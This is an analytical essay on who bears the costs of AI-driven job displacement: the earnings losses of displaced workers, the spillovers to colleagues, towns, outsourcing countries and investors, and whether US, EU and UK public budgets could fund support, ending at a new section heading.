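The classic studies draw heavily on factory workers, many of them in unionised plants in a deep slump. Pennsylvania's steel and other primary metal workers were still 40 percent behind in earnings after five years. Workers from professional, business and entertainment services were 14 percent behind, and those from finance, insurance and property only 3.5 percent. These smaller losses are weak evidence that office workers displaced by AI would lose less. Each of the two groups contained only about 200 people, and finance was growing quickly in the 1980s, so a bank clerk who lost one job could find a similar one. Displacement by AI would remove that advantage, because many people with the same skills would be looking for work while employers wanted fewer of them.

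Manning and Aguirre have made the most detailed attempt to identify who would cope. Their index of "adaptive capacity" covers 356 American occupations and combines four measures:

- the typical worker's savings, excluding homes, businesses and vehicles
- how similar the occupation's skills are to those of other jobs, with more weight on jobs that are expected to grow
- how many jobs there are in the places where its workers live
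- the share of its workers aged 55 or over, which lowers the score

The index gives each measure equal weight and ranks occupations from 0 to 100 by their workers' capacity to adapt. Of the 37.1 million workers in the quarter of the workforce most exposed to AI, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-average capacity to adapt, such as financial analysts, who score 99. Another 6.1 million, or 4.2 percent of the workforce, are in occupations that rank in the bottom quarter for adaptability, such as secretaries, who score 14, and general office clerks, who score 22. Programmers and accountants score only moderately among exposed occupations, because their skills are more specialised or more of them are older.

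The ranking is a sensible guide to who needs help first, but it doesn't measure how much anyone would lose. Savings are one of its four parts, and research that Manning and Aguirre cite suggests that they mainly give people more time to look for work. A severance payment worth two months' earnings let people search for longer but didn't noticeably raise their next wage. Transferable skills help modestly with pay. A 10-point increase in transferability goes with losses that are 1 to 4 percent smaller. The evidence on education conflicts. In one study, workers with a bachelor's degree took wage cuts of 20 percent after losing a job, compared with 3 percent for people who had not finished high school, while a Swedish study found that educated workers lost less.

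Manning and Aguirre also warn that these relationships come from periods when few people were displaced at once. If thousands of clerks moved into childcare, they could push down pay there. AI may also make redundant the same skills that now transfer between office jobs. Being able to write reports and summarise documents gives an analyst more options only while employers pay people to do those tasks.

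### What happened to people laid off in 2023–25

The newest data come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Worker Displacement* (2026), which counted 3.3 million Americans who, between 2023 and 2025, lost a job they had held for at least three years. About 1.5 million were managers and professionals, up from 1.1 million in the previous survey, according to the Bureau's *Long-tenured displaced workers by occupation of lost job and employment status*. That rise accounts for about 60 percent of the overall increase in displaced workers. The Bureau doesn't ask whether AI was the reason for the job loss.

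In January 2026, 31 percent of workers displaced from professional and technical services and 29.5 percent of those displaced from office support jobs were unemployed, compared with 18.3 percent of all displaced workers and 13 percent of those from production jobs. Office support staff were almost as likely to be back at work (64 percent) as production workers (65 percent). Production workers had lower unemployment because more of them had stopped looking for a job. Former information-industry employees did better than average, with 77 percent back at work.

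Pay has worsened more clearly. About 49 percent of displaced workers who moved from one full-time job to another earned at least as much as before, down from 62 percent two years earlier. By the Bureau's counts, 27 percent of those who reported their pay had taken a cut of 20 percent or more. Among people from professional and business services, cuts that large were just as common, at about 30 percent, although 57 percent earned at least as much as before. These groups are small, so differences of a few points mean little. Black Enterprise (2026) reported, using Revelio Labs data, that 40 percent of white-collar workers who changed roles in late 2025 took pay cuts of more than 10 percent, but that figure includes people who left by choice.

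These surveys have no comparison group and don't count the raises people would have received if they had kept their jobs, so they tend to show smaller losses than administrative records. They still suggest that displaced professionals face the same range of outcomes as other displaced workers, with many unharmed and a large minority taking large pay cuts.

### A worked example

Suppose an analyst who earns $90,000 loses the job, spends six months unemployed and then finds work that pays 20 percent less. The pay gap closes evenly over the next ten years.

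- Six months without pay costs $45,000.
- The new job pays $18,000 a year less at first and nothing less after ten years, so the average gap is $9,000. Over ten years that costs $90,000.

The total is $135,000, or one and a half years' pay, before discounting. Unemployment insurance is meant to replace only part of the first $45,000.

The table shows the loss under other assumptions. In the recession case, the analyst is unemployed for nine months and then takes a 30 percent pay cut that takes 15 years to make up. In the last case, the occupation never recovers, and the analyst works for another 20 years at 20 percent below the old salary.

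| Case | Total loss | Years of old pay | Discounted at 5% a year | Years of old pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap closes in 10 years | $135,000 | 1.5 | $120,000 | 1.3 |
| Recession | $270,000 | 3.0 | $221,000 | 2.5 |
| No recovery | $405,000 | 4.5 | $269,000 | 3.0 |

The discounted columns are comparable to Davis and von Wachter's results. The loss in the basic case is slightly smaller than their average for expansions, which seems reasonable for someone with savings and a degree. The loss in the recession case matches their average for recessions. The loss in the case without recovery is larger than their average for even the highest unemployment rates, but it isn't far-fetched. Manning and Aguirre cite a study in which displaced workers who moved to more skilled jobs caught up within seven years, while those who moved to less skilled jobs never did.

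The same analyst can therefore lose $135,000 or $405,000, and on the day of the layoff nobody can tell which. Most of the difference comes from years when the analyst is back at work and no longer counted as unemployed. All three cases assume that the old salary would only have kept up with inflation. If it would have grown faster, as pay did for the Pennsylvania workers who kept their jobs, the losses are larger.

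## Finding out who else pays

Economists use the word incidence for who ends up bearing a cost, which may not be the person it first falls on. The person who loses the job usually bears the largest single loss, but colleagues, other jobseekers, shopkeepers, foreign call-centre staff and pension savers can lose too. When one person's loss is another's gain, a government could in principle tax the winner to compensate the loser, but some losses benefit nobody and no tax can recover them.

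### Colleagues who keep their jobs

An employer that could replace a worker with software can use that option to hold down the worker's pay without laying anyone off. Suppose the insurer in the earlier example keeps its £40,000 claims handler, although AI could do the job for £36,000. The handler is in a poor position to ask for a raise and may accept a cut. If the price of the AI falls to £33,000 the following year, the most the employer has reason to pay the handler also falls to £33,000. Counts of displaced workers don't include this loss because nobody has been laid off. A union can also lose much of its bargaining power years before its members lose any jobs.

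The evidence that AI lowers pay in exposed occupations is weak, because studies have variously found a fall, a small rise and no change. Employers also have a reason not to cut pay too far, since the staff they most want to keep can leave.

AI can also reduce the value of experience. In the customer-support experiment, beginners gained far more from an AI assistant than veterans. If a new recruit with AI does nearly as well as someone with ten years' service, the employer has less reason to pay extra for experience. Manning and Aguirre cite research finding that earlier technologies that made workers more productive had almost no effect on younger workers' earnings but reduced those of older workers. Experienced staff could therefore keep their jobs, as American payroll data suggest they have so far, and still see their pay stagnate.

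### Workers who face new competitors

When displaced office workers move into other jobs, they add to the supply of labour there. Suppose 500,000 clerks who earned $45,000 move into shops and care homes, where 5 million people earn $36,000. The number of workers there rises by 10 percent. If pay falls by 3 percent as a result, the existing staff lose $1,080 each, or $5.4 billion a year in total. The clerks, who now earn $34,920, lose about $5 billion a year in total. More than half of the loss falls on people whom AI never displaced, and they would get nothing from a programme that supports only displaced workers.

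The 3 percent is an assumption, and economists disagree about how far extra workers lower pay. The $5.4 billion in lost pay, or whatever the true figure is, goes to the owners of the shops and care homes and to their customers.

Competition should be strongest in jobs that people can enter quickly. A 50-year-old payroll clerk can start in a shop within weeks but would need years to become an electrician. Displacement could therefore lower pay for shop assistants and carers while barely affecting pay in the skilled trades. Many people stay in office work and compete for jobs that AI may take over next. Caelan Wilkie-Rogers, in Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, found that half of the call-centre workers who moved on in middle-income countries went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

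### Clerks and professionals

A displaced lawyer loses more income than a displaced receptionist, but the receptionist is more likely to run out of money. *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 6.1 million Americans are in jobs with high exposure to AI and little capacity to adapt, and that about 86 percent of them are women. The group includes 2.5 million office clerks and 1.7 million secretaries, two of its largest occupations, as well as almost a million receptionists and more than 800,000 medical secretaries.

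Some of these workers are worse off because they are older. Among Americans who lost jobs in the Great Recession, those aged 55 to 64 were about 16 percentage points less likely to find work afterwards than those aged 35 to 44.

Other countries show a similar pattern. In March 2026 the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, published a brief on generative AI and gender. Diversity UK's *Women face greater risks from generative AI, warns ILO report* says that about 29 percent of occupations dominated by women are exposed to generative AI, compared with 16 percent of those dominated by men. At the highest level of risk, the shares are 16 and 3 percent. The ILO attributes the difference largely to the concentration of women in clerical and administrative work. Each occupation counts equally however many people work in it, so these figures are not shares of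 women's jobs.

This doesn't mean that women have lost more so far. The clearest losses are among young people in occupations such as programming, where most workers are men, and several clerical occupations rank low on current use of AI despite high potential exposure. If AI spreads through clerical work in the next few years, the typical displaced worker will change from a young graduate who was never hired to a middle-aged woman with modest savings, and a support scheme designed around today's losses would suit her poorly.

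### The junior posts in which people learn

Some of the people who will lose out haven't started work yet. In *Borrowed expertise* (Brookings, 2026), Niam Yaraghi argues that today's gains from AI depend on people who built their judgment before it existed. They know what to ask and can spot a confident wrong answer because they spent years drafting, analysing and being corrected. Firms now give much of that routine work to AI and hire fewer beginners, so in 15 or 20 years there may be too few people able to direct AI.

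Yaraghi cites research by Seyed Mahdi Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger, who analysed CVs and job adverts covering 65 million workers at 280,000 firms. Junior hiring fell sharply at companies that adopted generative AI, compared with those that didn't, while senior employment hardly changed. Firms that adopt AI may differ from others in ways that also affect hiring, but the result is consistent with the payroll data. It is good evidence that junior posts are disappearing, but it doesn't yet show whether there will be a shortage of experts.

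A firm might let this happen because it pays for training that its rivals can benefit from. Suppose a trainee accountant costs £45,000 a year in pay and supervision and does routine work for which the firm would otherwise pay £40,000. The training costs the firm £5,000 a year. If AI can do the same work for £10,000, the training costs £35,000 a year, or £105,000 over three years. A rival that has trained nobody can hire the accountant by offering slightly higher pay. Each firm does better by waiting for others to train people, but if they all wait, there is nobody to hire. Yaraghi calls this a coordination failure, which industry associations, professional bodies or governments would have to solve.

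The first of three main replies is that AI could teach beginners, perhaps better than a busy manager does. Yaraghi accepts that it could, but says that the students he sees ask for answers instead of hints, and that a product that withheld answers would lose customers. His claim about students is a teacher's observation, and a firm that wanted trained staff could require them to use a tool that withholds answers.

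A shortage of experts would also raise their pay, giving firms and young people a reason to invest in training again. That would eventually end the shortage, but training takes years, and by then the people who missed out on it in the 2020s would be in their forties.

The most serious reply is that the world may need fewer human experts. Yaraghi relies on an experiment with 2023 models, in which consultants using AI did much worse on a task beyond the AI's abilities. The better AI becomes at unfamiliar problems, the less a missing generation of specialists would matter.

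Who else pays therefore depends on whether AI becomes reliable. If gains stay small because people have to keep checking AI's work, a shortage of people who can check it would be expensive and would reduce the gains further. If AI becomes reliable, the economy can manage with fewer experts, though the graduates who were never hired still lose out. Senior staff benefit in either case as long as they are scarce.

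### Towns that depend on office work

When people lose their salaries, the places where they used to spend them lose income too. Manning and colleagues mapped the workers who are highly exposed to AI and poorly placed to adapt. These workers hold 3.9 percent of US jobs, but their share ranges from 2.4 to 6.9 percent across metropolitan areas. The highest shares are in smaller places, especially college towns such as Laramie, Wyoming, and Stillwater, Oklahoma, and state capitals such as Springfield, Illinois, and Frankfort, Kentucky. Large cities have more of these workers in total, and technology centres such as San Jose and Seattle have many exposed workers who are better able to adapt.

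A town with 100,000 jobs might have 6,900 in this group. If a third of those disappeared and each worker who lost one was $25,000 worse off in the first year, the town's income would fall by about $58 million. When someone in a Danish household lost a job, the household cut its spending by about 30 percent of the lost income, according to research that Manning and Aguirre cite. At that rate, these households' spending would fall by about $17 million, much of it in local shops, restaurants and services, whose staff would then lose hours or jobs.

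Falling house prices could spread the loss to people who never competed with AI. Homes last for decades, so when people leave a town the number of homes stays the same and prices can fall a long way. A retired teacher who owns a house there would lose wealth, while tenants and first-time buyers would benefit. American local governments rely heavily on property taxes, so they would have to cut services or raise tax rates on the people who stay.

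This chain is plausible but uncertain. The evidence for it comes mainly from factory towns, where one closure could remove a large share of local jobs. Office work is more scattered, and public employers in state capitals may be slower than private firms to dismiss clerks. The map also gives each occupation the same score everywhere, so it shows where clerical jobs are, but not how hard it would be for a town's clerks to find other work. Swedish research finds that displaced workers lose considerably more in sparsely populated areas than in dense ones.

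### Countries that sell office services

A government can at least try to tax winners who live in its own country. CNA's *Outsourcing jobs in Philippines and India come under threat* (2026) reports that outsourcing employs millions of people in India and the Philippines, whose governments may not have that option.

Suppose an American insurer pays a company in Manila $10 million a year to answer calls and replaces it with AI software that costs $7 million. The insurer's owners and customers gain $3 million, and the AI supplier receives $7 million. The Philippines loses $10 million of export income, along with the taxes and spending it supported. The world may be richer, but the Philippine government cannot tax any of the new income.

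Call centres offer the best early evidence. Revelio Labs, a firm that tracks employment, found that worldwide call-centre employment was 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. In 70 quarterly readings since 2009, employment was lower than a year earlier only in the last eight, and the latest fall was the steepest. The decline began in rich countries. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment used to move in line with other office jobs, but since ChatGPT's release it has stalled or fallen while other office jobs have kept growing.

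Better jobs exist in the same countries, but few call-centre workers get them. Only 10.8 percent of those who moved went into technical support, customer success (helping clients get more from a product), or software and data, where median pay rises by 7 to 13 percent.

The Philippine industry's own figures are more positive. Contact centres and related business services added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to the economist JC Punongbayan's *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (The Straits Times, 2026). That brought their total to 1.68 million, according to Ayeng's *AI remains helpful to contact centers* (2026). The wider outsourcing industry employed about 1.9 million people and earned $40 billion, or roughly $21,000 per worker.

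Both sets of figures could be right. The Philippine count is for 2025, while the steepest fall in Revelio's data came later. AI may also be helping firms move the remaining calls to cheaper countries. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune that when language is easier to trade across borders, so is labour. In the United States, the number of customer service representatives has fallen from 2,859,000 in 2023 to 2,753,000, according to Contact Center Pipeline (2026), a trade magazine. American centres lose 30 to 45 percent of their staff each year, so they can shrink without laying anyone off. Philippine centres may be growing partly because some American ones have stopped hiring.

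The industry's expectations have fallen, though. Its association once hoped for 2.5 million jobs by 2028. *The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026) reports that the association now expects between 1.85 and 2.14 million, and that revenue is still rising while job growth slows. The low end of that range is slightly below the current number of jobs. Punongbayan reads the change partly as a correction of an ambitious target, which would have needed growth of 9.6 percent a year, compared with the 3.7 percent achieved in 2025. Separately, American proposals to bring call centres home could discourage clients from expanding in the Philippines even before they become law.

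Manila Bulletin (2025) reported a World Bank finding that the Philippines faces more displacement by AI than one would expect of a middle-income country, with over 40 percent of employment in routine work. In poorer countries, a small share of jobs is exposed, but these include many of the entry-level office jobs that have given women and young people a way into secure work.

### Investors, lenders and savers

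If AI raises profits less than investors expect, owners of capital lose as well. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee wrote in the November 2026 *Financial Stability Report* that AI investment had supported global growth, but that its financing was connecting different parts of the financial system and making trouble in one more likely to spread to another.

Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports the Bank of England's estimate that the largest cloud companies will issue more than $305 billion of bonds this year, more than double last year's amount. The Bank also estimates that their debts and other commitments, including leases and guarantees that don't appear on their balance sheets, exceed $4 trillion. It warned that these commitments could come under strain if investors lowered their expectations of AI revenue.

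Lenders can lose money if AI pays off late, as well as if it fails. A shareholder who can wait ten years may still profit from late gains, but a data-centre company has to repay its loans on the agreed dates, and its chips lose value while it waits for customers. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, has named late profits as a risk to financial stability (EconoTimes, *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability*, 2026). Delayed gains could therefore cause a financial crisis even if the optimists were right about the technology.

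People who own no shares may already be paying. The Bank thinks borrowing for AI may be pushing up interest rates around the world. If this added a quarter of a percentage point to mortgage rates, a household owing £200,000 would pay about £500 more a year.

A fall in share prices would also reach workers through their employers, because households that feel poorer spend less and firms respond by cutting staff. *Downside Risk to the Stock Market and Consumption* (2026), by Indrajit Mitra and David Rapach of the Atlanta Fed, studies falls of 25, 35 and 50 percent in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. It projects declines in consumer spending that are large by historical standards, and finds that spending has become more sensitive to share prices over time. By another estimate, reported in EconoTimes' *AI Investment Pullback Could Slow U.S. Consumption Through Falling Stock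 Values* (2026), share wealth accounted for about half of the 2 percent growth in American consumption in 2025.

The same worker can then lose both earnings and savings. The analyst on $90,000 in the earlier example lost about $270,000 in a recession. If the analyst also had $200,000 of retirement savings in shares, a 35 percent fall would remove $70,000 and bring the total loss to $340,000. Someone who keeps the shares may recover the $70,000, but an unemployed person who has to sell them to pay the rent will not. BBC's *Bank of England warns of AI bubble risk* describes how the dotcom crash of 2000 caused both job losses and a fall in savings. This time, AI could take over some of the work before firms start hiring again.

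Savings offer some protection if AI makes companies much more profitable, because a displaced analyst's pension fund grows as the salary disappears. If the gains are small, the analyst loses the salary without that protection. A clerk who owns no shares loses little in a market crash, but had no protection to begin with.

Forecasters take the risk of an AI market crash seriously but don't say when one might happen. The International Monetary Fund warned of an AI-driven market correction in October, according to The Irish Times' *International Monetary Fund warns of AI-driven market correction in global economy* (2026). On 4 December, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, said that a crash in AI shares could slow growth in 2027 and 2028, as Common Dreams' *A Pretty Doom and Gloom Scenario* (2026) reported. According to Xinhua's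 *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026* (2026), the OECD also found that households were drawing on their savings to keep spending, which leaves them less able to absorb a shock. The OECD still considers gains more likely than losses, and expects AI to add 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points a year to productivity growth if people use it more widely and intensively.

### Who gains

Firms that replace staff with AI keep the saving at first. Competition then forces them to pass some of it on to customers. If every insurer can settle claims more cheaply, one of them will eventually cut its premiums to win customers, and the others will have to follow. The gain moves from shareholders to millions of policyholders, each of whom may save a few pounds a year. That is fair to the customers but awkward for a government that wants to tax the gain, because profits are easier to tax than lower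 prices.

AI suppliers gain as long as their sales cover the cost of training models and building data centres. Chipmakers are safer because they are paid before anyone knows whether the AI is profitable. If suppliers fail, buyers can still benefit, because a new owner could buy a bankrupt supplier's data centre cheaply and charge less for using it.

Manual workers may gain too. When AI makes a country richer, people spend part of the extra income on building work, repairs, meals out and care, which AI does not yet provide, and pay in those jobs rises. If AI adds little income, pay rises less, and competition from displaced office workers could lower it in jobs that are easy to enter. Electricians and plumbers have the best chance of gaining whether AI adds a lot of income or a little.

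| Group | Delayed gains | Small gains | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colleagues who keep their jobs | Pay stagnates, then may recover | Pay stays under pressure | Conflicting |
| Workers in easily entered jobs | Pay falls, then rises with demand | Lasting loss | Mostly theory |
| Skilled manual workers | Gain later | Little change | Mostly theory |
| Clerical workers | Large loss; many retire before the gains arrive | Large, lasting loss | Good on who is vulnerable, little on actual losses |
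| Professionals | Loss, partly offset by savings and new work | Larger loss, possibly with falling savings | Good from past layoffs, early for AI |
| Future cohorts | Slow start; some never catch up | Lasting loss, plus a shortage of experts | Good on fewer junior posts, speculative on expertise |
| Towns dependent on office work | Temporary slump if people stay | Long decline | Mostly from factory towns |
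| Countries selling office services | Lose jobs; gains arise mainly abroad | Lose jobs, with few gains anywhere | Call-centre decline, but Philippine growth |
| Lenders to AI companies | Losses if loans fall due first | Heavy losses | Official warnings |
| Shareholders and pension savers | Possible crash, then recovery | Lasting loss | Official warnings and past crashes |
| Owners of firms using AI | Gain after early costs | Small gain | Few firms report higher profits |
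| AI suppliers | Gain if they survive the wait | Many lose; chipmakers keep past profits | Fast sales growth, uncertain profits |
| Buyers of office services | Large gain later | Small gain | Plausible, hard to measure |

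## Checking what public budgets could pay

Most of the people who lose from displacement will look to the government for help just as it starts collecting less tax from them. Whether it can afford to help depends on how much it can collect from the winners, and governments tax most of the winners' gains more lightly than they tax wages.

### How one lost salary reaches the budget

Suppose an American insurer pays an analyst $90,000 a year. The federal government collects about $25,000 a year from the job in income tax and payroll tax, the tax on wages that funds Social Security and part of Medicare. The insurer then replaces the analyst with AI that costs $80,000 a year. It saves about $17,000 a year, including its share of the payroll tax, and pays 21 percent corporate tax on the saving, or about $3,500. If a fifth of the AI's price is profit, the supplier pays about $3,400 in corporate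 tax. The government also taxes the supplier's staff, but it collects only about $7,000 from the two companies' profits, compared with $25,000 from the analyst's job.

If the analyst finds another job at $72,000, the tax on the new salary is about $18,000, and the government roughly breaks even. If the analyst doesn't find a job, the government loses the $18,000 and also pays benefits. The budget loss depends mainly on how long people stay out of work and how far their pay falls.

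Even the $7,000 is uncertain. A supplier that makes a loss pays no corporate tax. If competition forces the insurer to cut its premiums, its customers keep the saving and nobody pays tax on it. The supplier may also be foreign. In *Addressing AI-Induced Labor Market Risks Through Enhanced Individual Capital Income*, Greenberg Gelbwaser, Kaplan and Lichtinger (2025) point out that workers can lose jobs in one country while profits go to firms headquartered in another.

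### Why the deficit can grow along with the economy

Bastani and colleagues put these effects into one equation for the primary deficit, which is the gap between a government's spending and its revenue before it pays interest on its debt. Every item is a share of value added, a measure of national income slightly smaller than GDP:

*deficit = public services − tax on wages − tax on capital income − tax on consumption − everything else*

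"Everything else" is other taxes minus pensions, benefits and remaining spending. The economists assume it grows in line with the economy. Governments in the European Union collect 37 percent of wages and 19.6 percent of capital income in tax, so each €100 that moves from workers to owners costs governments €17.40.

In the main scenario, described earlier, AI starts out 20 percent cheaper than people and output grows by 12 percent. The labour share falls by about 4.5 points, so tax revenue grows more slowly than the economy, which raises the deficit by 0.79 points of value added. Public services employ many people, so higher wages make them slightly more expensive compared with other things, which adds another 0.09 points. The total increase is 0.87 points, about two-thirds of what the European Commission expects an ageing population to add to public spending between 2022 and 2070.

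This result assumes that people want more health care and education as they get richer, and that governments provide it. If governments instead hold the quantity of public services fixed, the deficit falls by 1.54 points, and private consumption grows by 17 percent while schools and hospitals provide no more than before. Services could grow by 7.3 percent without widening the deficit, which is less than the 11.3 percent that people would want.

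Automating public services faster doesn't stop the deficit from rising. The deficit rises by 0.92 points if capital takes over as many tasks in public services as in the private sector, compared with 0.83 if it takes over none. The services cost less to run, but the additional income goes to capital owners, who pay less tax on it, and people want more services as the economy grows.

Governments could close the gap by raising pensions and other cash benefits only in line with prices. The share of value added spent on these benefits would then fall by about 2 points, more than enough to cover the extra deficit. Pensioners would keep their purchasing power but become poorer relative to everyone else.

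The outcome also depends on who owns the AI and where its income is taxed. If foreign investors own all the additional capital and pay tax on its income in their own countries, the deficit rises by 2.9 points whether or not governments expand services. If European governments tax that income where firms use the capital, the deficit rises by 0.8 points when services expand. Countries that tax wages much more heavily than capital are the most vulnerable. In the main scenario, the deficit rises by 0.41 points in Luxembourg, where the tax rates on wages and capital are about 7 points apart, and by 1.43 points in Slovakia, where they are 29 points apart.

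Bastani and colleagues assume that everyone whose tasks move to a machine finds other work at the going wage, so their model leaves out unemployment. They expect that job losses would make the budget worse. In their figures, wages are about 52 percent of value added. By a rough calculation, if 2 percent of workers on average pay lost their jobs and found no other work, governments would lose wage taxes worth about 0.4 percent of value added. Paying those workers 60 percent of their old salaries would cost another 0.6 percent. This fairly small rise in unemployment would therefore more than double the increase in the deficit.

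### Four American scenarios and five conclusions

*How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) starts from Congressional Budget Office (CBO) projections in which US federal debt rises from 101 percent of GDP in 2026 to 175 percent in 2056. It then adds faster growth from AI and assumes that Congress doesn't change its policies.

| Scenario | Extra productivity growth per year | Fall in number of workers | Who gets the extra income | Debt in 2056, % of GDP |
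|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBO projection | – | – | – | 175 |
| Shared growth | 0.5 points | None | Everyone, in proportion to income | 136 |
| Unequal growth | 0.5 points | None | Richest fifth | 126 |
| Job losses | 0.5 points | 2% | Richest fifth | 126 |
| Capital wins | 1 point | 6% | Owners of capital in the richest fifth | 126 |

The summary *How the rise of AI matters for fiscal policy* draws five conclusions. The first is that faster growth improves the budget, but much of the improvement depends on Congress holding down spending in a way it hasn't in the past. In the shared-growth scenario, debt is 39 points lower than in the CBO projection. Of those points, 2 come from higher revenue relative to GDP, 7 from the economy outgrowing the existing debt, and 30 from spending growing more slowly than GDP. For example, Social Security payments to people who have already retired rise only with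 prices. The budgets that Congress sets each year, for defence, research, transport and much else, shrink from 6.1 to 4.5 percent of GDP, although in practice such spending has kept up with GDP for decades.

According to Columbia Gorge News, Elmendorf said AI could improve the budget if the government did nothing about the disruption, but that doing nothing was "not what I would recommend as a citizen".

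They also conclude that more inequality improves the budget further, as long as policy stays the same. The richest fifth of households pay an average of 25.9 percent of their income in federal tax, compared with 20.6 percent for all households, so the government collects more when the extra income goes to them. The government would also face stronger demands to redistribute that income.

The third is that job losses might not change the budget by themselves, though they would create pressure to spend more on the people affected. This is the weakest of the five as a guide to displacement, because it assumes that other people make up the lost work by working longer hours or becoming more skilled. In the job-loss scenario, about 3 million people are out of work at any time, yet GDP is the same as it would have been without the job losses. If nobody made up the lost work, GDP would be lower and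 debt would fall by less. The economists also leave out the extra means-tested benefits that unemployed people would claim.

Their fourth conclusion is that the government gains much less from growth when the income goes to capital. They estimate that additional capital income is taxed at about 15 percent, averaged across different kinds of income and allowing for tax evasion. The rate is about 6 percent on new equipment that only just pays for itself, because firms can deduct much of the cost. It rises to about 28 percent on unusually high profits, counting corporate and capital gains taxes. As a result, productivity growth twice as fast reduces debt by the same 49 points. If the government taxed the extra income at the richest fifth's average rate, debt would be 94 points lower, at about 81 percent of GDP.

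Finally, they recommend that Congress insure against the worst outcomes now, for example by starting small programmes that it could expand quickly. Waiting for certainty risks acting too late. Much of the policy debate about the surge of Chinese imports in the 2000s took place after the damage had become entrenched.

The paper has no scenario in which many people lose work and productivity barely grows. The economists mention a future in which AI has little effect on productivity, jobs or inequality, and reasonably conclude that it would raise few new problems for the budget. But in every scenario with job losses, productivity also grows at least half a point a year faster. The 49-point improvement comes from that growth, so it wouldn't happen if productivity barely grew, but the unemployed would still need support.

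### What official forecasts already include

According to Fortune (2026), the CBO's baseline assumes that AI will make output 1 percent higher in 2036 than it would otherwise have been. The agency expects unemployment to peak at 4.6 percent in 2026 and then fall to 4.2 percent. The baseline therefore includes modest gains from AI but no large-scale displacement of workers.

Even so, the debt keeps growing. The Congressional Budget Office projects that interest payments will rise from 3.2 percent of GDP in 2025 to 4.6 percent in 2036, according to *CBO's February 2026 Budget and Economic Outlook*, a summary by the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, which campaigns for lower deficits. Social Security's retirement fund will run out in 2032, according to the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. Payroll tax provides most of the fund's income, so large losses of office jobs would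 bring that date forward.

The Trump administration is more optimistic. According to *Can AI avert the impending federal budget crisis?* (2026), an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, it projects that the economy will grow 3 percent a year and the deficit will halve over ten years, apparently relying heavily on AI. In *How Will AI Impact the Federal Budget?*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Gaudette and Moller (2026) expect AI to help the budget but not to come close to closing the deficit, and they expect the costs to come before the gains.

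Britain could absorb even less of a shortfall in growth. Its official forecaster, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), expects public debt to peak at about 97 percent of GDP in 2028–29. In the OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026), productivity growth half a percentage point above forecast, whatever the cause, could reduce annual borrowing by £50 billion, while growth half a point below forecast could increase it by £40 billion. The government is on course to meet its main budget target with only £15 billion to spare, so it could easily miss the target if it counts on AI and the gains are small.

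British projections also depend heavily on how fast benefits rise. The OBR (2026) estimated in July that raising working-age and other non-pension benefits only in line with prices would cut spending on them from 6.4 to 3.1 percent of GDP by 2075–76. The payments would also fall by more than half relative to average earnings. A finance ministry that counts on this saving is assuming that support for displaced workers will keep falling relative to what other people earn.

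### A bill of $150 billion

Paying $50,000 a year to each of the 3 million people out of work in Dynan and colleagues' job-loss scenario would cost $150 billion a year. The $50,000 would replace most of a clerk's salary but only about half of the analyst's. CRFB (2026) gives a federal deficit of $1.9 trillion for 2026, or 5.8 percent of GDP, which implies a GDP of about $32 trillion. The support would cost a little under half a percent of GDP.

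In the earlier example, in which AI took over 3 percent of the economy's tasks, national income rose by 0.15 percent at a cost saving of 5 percent and by 1.2 percent at a saving of 40 percent. If the federal government collects about a sixth of any extra income, the gains would pay for the following:

| | 5% cost saving | 40% cost saving |
|---|---|---|
| Extra output | $48 billion | $384 billion |
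| Extra federal revenue | $8 billion | $64 billion |
| Share of the $150 billion | 5% | 43% |

Output would have to rise by about 2.8 percent to cover the whole bill. The 1 percent rise the CBO forecasts by 2036 would cover about a third of it.

The revenue figures are also generous, because they assume the government taxes all income at the same rate. In the example, workers lose income and owners gain it. If we apply the average tax rate of 20.6 percent to the workers' loss and Dynan and colleagues' 15 percent to the owners' gain, revenue rises by only about $16 billion with a 40 percent cost saving. With a 5 percent saving, it falls by about $45 billion, although the country is slightly richer. The revenue loss would be smaller if the displaced workers were mostly low-paid, since they pay less tax. It would also shrink over time if investment raised wages again.

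Greenberg Gelbwaser and colleagues reach more optimistic results for OECD countries. They calculate how much extra growth each country would need to pay for higher unemployment. Australia's budget could absorb a 12.5-point rise in the unemployment rate if AI added about 0.25 percentage points to annual growth. If AI added 1 point, no country's budget would get worse even if unemployment rose by 20 points. At 0.1 points, roughly Acemoglu's forecast, Australia's budget could absorb a rise of only about 5 points.

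Those estimates cover only existing benefits, which are often low or run out. The economists assume that each additional unemployed person costs the same, that revenue grows in step with GDP whoever gets the income, and that budgets still look as they did in 2019. The results are therefore a reasonable guide to whether governments could keep paying those benefits if unemployment rose, but not to whether they could replace most of a displaced worker's salary. Countries such as France, Belgium and Finland need the most growth, mainly because their benefits are more generous.

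### What "cannot afford it" means

The government could still raise the $150 billion a year from existing incomes. Spread evenly, this would cost each person still in work about $900 a year. The 2025 tax law reduced projected federal revenue by $4.9 trillion over a decade, according to American Action Forum (2026), a policy institute. That is more than three times the cost of the support per year. Congress passed those tax cuts when debt was already about as large as GDP, so the limit on support at this level of displacement is mostly political.

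The politics are harder if the gains are small, because the money has to come from people's existing incomes. Those who pay may not believe that AI caused the job losses, and economists would struggle to prove it.

Larger losses would also run into economic limits. If all 15 million workers in Goldman Sachs' forecast needed $50,000 a year at once, the bill would be $750 billion, or 2.3 percent of GDP. That is unlikely, because most would find other work during the decade. In Korinek and colleagues' most extreme scenario, the bill reaches 9 percent of GDP, though the country would be much richer. Taxes on that scale would change how much people work, save and invest, and some capital would move abroad. This would happen sooner in smaller countries. Greenberg Gelbwaser and colleagues note that small open economies have less power over multinational firms than the United States and usually pay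 more to borrow.

### When borrowing makes sense

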